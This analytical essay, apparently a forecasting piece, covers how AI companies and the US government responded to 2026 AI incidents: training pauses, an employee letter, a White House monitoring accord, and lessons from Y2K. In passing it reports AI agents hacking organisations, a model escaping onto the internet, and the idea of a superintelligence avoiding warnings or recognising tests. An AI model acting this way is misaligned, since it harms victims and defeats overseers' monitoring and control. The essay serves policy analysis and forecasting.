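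A pause costs money, so it is better evidence of concern than a statement. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that OpenAI would not invent an incident that forced it to stop training, though he promises to admit he was wrong if the company turns out to have needed to rearrange its chips anyway. But he thinks removing any single company would slow AI progress by less than 10%, since its staff and funding would probably go to competitors. OpenAI's pauses delayed progress very little, so they should affect an estimate of catastrophic risk mainly through what they suggest about the company's future conduct.

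On 30 November, Anthropic announced a longer delay, postponing the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to areas such as security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it is weaker evidence of how companies respond to incidents, but it may still be evidence that a leading company will slow down before it has to.

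The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one, and that the company kept releasing products. It also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors in its October share prospectus. The disclosure helps Anthropic's case more than the critic's, because a company can face legal action over a false prospectus, and the post accepts that something was probably postponed.

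### The letter and Kokotajlo's estimate

In late July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask anyone to pause yet. It focuses on AI systems that do AI research and does not mention Hugging Face, so many signatories might have supported it without the attack.

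Shakeel Hashim, who edits the newsletter *Transformer*, thinks the letter addresses a coordination problem. Each company believes that stopping alone would achieve nothing, so it helps if each learns that the others might stop too. The same problem exists between the United States and China, but a letter from American companies does much less to solve it there.

Daniel Kokotajlo became noticeably more hopeful after reading it. His group, the AI Futures Project, sorts the future by how people respond to the approach of superintelligence:

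- Nobody does anything in particular.
- One leading company spends a lead of one to six months on safety research.
- One country sabotages its rival's AI projects.
- The leading countries agree to slow down together and proceed carefully.
- The leading countries agree to stop.

The overall chance of survival is the average of the chances of survival under each of these responses, weighted by how likely each response is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the letter makes a response with a 30% chance of survival 10 percentage points less likely and one with a 70% chance 10 points more likely. The overall chance of survival then rises by 4 percentage points.

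Kokotajlo wrote that the letter had made the better responses more likely. Alexander calculated that this raised Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance of survival by a single-digit number of percentage points. He agreed with the change, while Nate Soares called the letter too little, too late. The letter contained no news about how AI models behave, so the forecast clearly changed because of how people responded. But the size of the change depends on guesses about the chance of survival under each response, which nobody can test.

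By the end of November, companies had begun to propose some of the tools the letter asked for. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text, and published its own record. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Amodei asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside companies and limits on the speed of development. He also said Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Most of these were still proposals. Anthropic had adopted the waiting period and begun to let in outside evaluators, but both steps were voluntary.

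### The White House accord

The most prominent response from the US government is also voluntary. On 29 September six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the four layers of control the accord calls for: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, outside auditors, and an independent committee of the board. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

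CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also aim for their board committees to meet by the January date. The accord was still nonbinding, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). But anyone will soon be able to check whether the companies met the deadlines, which makes the accord more useful as evidence than a general promise.

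Anthropic and then OpenAI had earlier made a voluntary commitment to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi praises the commitment but says the companies have not fully kept it, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. Auditors hired under the accord could face the same obstacle.

Existing law may have more force. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, and a new federal task force is considering how liability law applies to them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the task force was due to report within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or by early February 2027.

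### What came out under pressure

OpenAI was slow to discover its role in the July attack, which Hugging Face had already made public by then. But OpenAI came forward within a day of finding out, so the timing does not suggest that it wanted to hide the attack. It is more worrying that the companies found so much once they had a reason to look. OpenAI's case led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three breaches, and Meta disclosed another hacking case on 6 August, as Digital Spirits recounts. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

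These reviews are a good response. They also suggest that the companies had been monitoring their agents poorly, and that an attack with no outside victim might have gone unnoticed for much longer. A forecaster who had assumed close monitoring should raise their estimate of the chance that people notice a loss of control too late, then lower it only as far as the new monitoring improves detection.

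### Why some warnings get a response

Digital Spirits argues that earlier incidents should have prepared officials for the July attack but drew little reaction, partly because of who reported them and how. Anthropic described Claude Mythos's escape onto the internet in a 244-page technical document. Only a few specialist outlets covered JadePuffer. The public learned about the Mexican government breaches from small security firms because Anthropic did not issue a dedicated alert. In July, by contrast, the AI companies themselves told people that the incidents mattered.

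The Chinese espionage campaign is a problem for this explanation. Anthropic announced it in a dedicated report and it made front pages, but the urgency was gone within a month. The July attack also had a well-known victim and a plot that resembled science fiction, and the agents exploited previously unknown flaws. An announcement by the developer probably helps a warning get attention without being enough to keep it. If so, companies have some control over which warnings people hear, and a quiet reaction is poor evidence that an incident was minor.

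Attention does not guarantee useful action either. People also have to blame AI for the harm, conclude that it needs restraint, and have a workable policy ready in time. COVID-19 caused at least 15 million excess deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. People still dispute where the virus came from, and it could be just as hard to prove that AI had helped someone make a new virus.

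The response to an incident may depend more on visible disruption than on technical seriousness. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, which shut its pipeline as a precaution. The resulting petrol shortages prompted the White House to respond. Hackers who cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015 carried out a technically harder attack, but the power came back within hours and few people outside the security field remember it.

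A large reaction can also increase the risk. After the July attack, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open AI security tools, in response to Hugging Face having struggled to get help from the leading American models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance mostly as lobbying for open models. Such models help defenders, but attackers can use them too, and developers cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

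*How will the world respond to "AI x-risk warning shots"* (Kidd, 2022) considers whether the reactions to COVID-19 and Hiroshima could predict the reaction to a warning about AI. Hiroshima is a discouraging precedent, because the Soviet Union responded by speeding up its own bomb project. But within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests. Because these outcomes differed, a forecaster who considers only one of them will be overconfident about how governments would respond to an AI incident.

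Many of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise expected society to respond to early disasters. The concerned group's median forecast of existential catastrophe was lower if AI killed large numbers of people than if it did not, which makes sense if they expected the deaths to lead to protective rules. The weak parts of the 2026 response are little evidence against these expectations, because the participants were imagining mass deaths and nobody is known to have died in the July attack.

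Alexander also takes some hope from the fact that people start paying attention once a problem is happening. But he expects a superintelligent system to understand this and avoid giving a useful warning. If he is right, a good response to the clumsy agents of 2026 is much weaker evidence of how people would handle a system that can plan around their reactions.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

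A successful response makes it harder to tell later whether the warning was right. In the 1990s engineers warned that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would confuse 2000 with 1900. Governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong on the day, and people have argued ever since whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the engineers had exaggerated the danger.

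Critics of the Y2K repairs, such as the economist John Quiggin, pointed out that Italy and South Korea spent comparatively little, and many American schools and small businesses made few repairs, yet they had few serious problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that these places relied less on old custom-built software and benefited from products that suppliers had already fixed. Some faults still caused harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong assessments of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

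The year 2000 fault was never in doubt, because engineers could set a test machine's clock forward and watch a program fail. Critics argue instead that it would have been cheaper to repair the less important systems after they broke. Nobody could make repairs after an existential catastrophe, so even if the critics are right about the year 2000, their argument applies only to AI failures that people could recover from.

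The most informative part of the record comes from places that made few repairs after an incident, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone worried about AI puts the chance of a deadly AI attack by 2030 at 30% if companies change nothing and 5% if they adopt strong safeguards, while a sceptic puts it at 2% and 1%. If companies change nothing and no attack comes, the sceptic gave that outcome a 98% chance and the worried person gave it 70%, so the result favours the sceptic by 1.4 to 1. If companies adopt the safeguards and no attack comes, the chances were 99% and 95%, so the result is almost no evidence for the sceptic's view.

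Someone who warned of a disaster could abuse this by crediting any small precaution with preventing it. To avoid that, forecasters can give a separate probability for each possible response and define those responses beforehand. For the White House accord, they would have to decide now whether hiring auditors and writing minimum standards is enough to change their forecast for 2027.

Developers can also run a test similar to setting the clock forward, in which they run the same model in isolation with and without the new precautions. OpenAI made this kind of comparison when it tested its product safeguards on ExploitGym. If a future model attacks only when the safeguards are off, a year without incidents can be credited to them. If it behaves well either way, the warning was probably wrong about that model, unless the model recognised the test.
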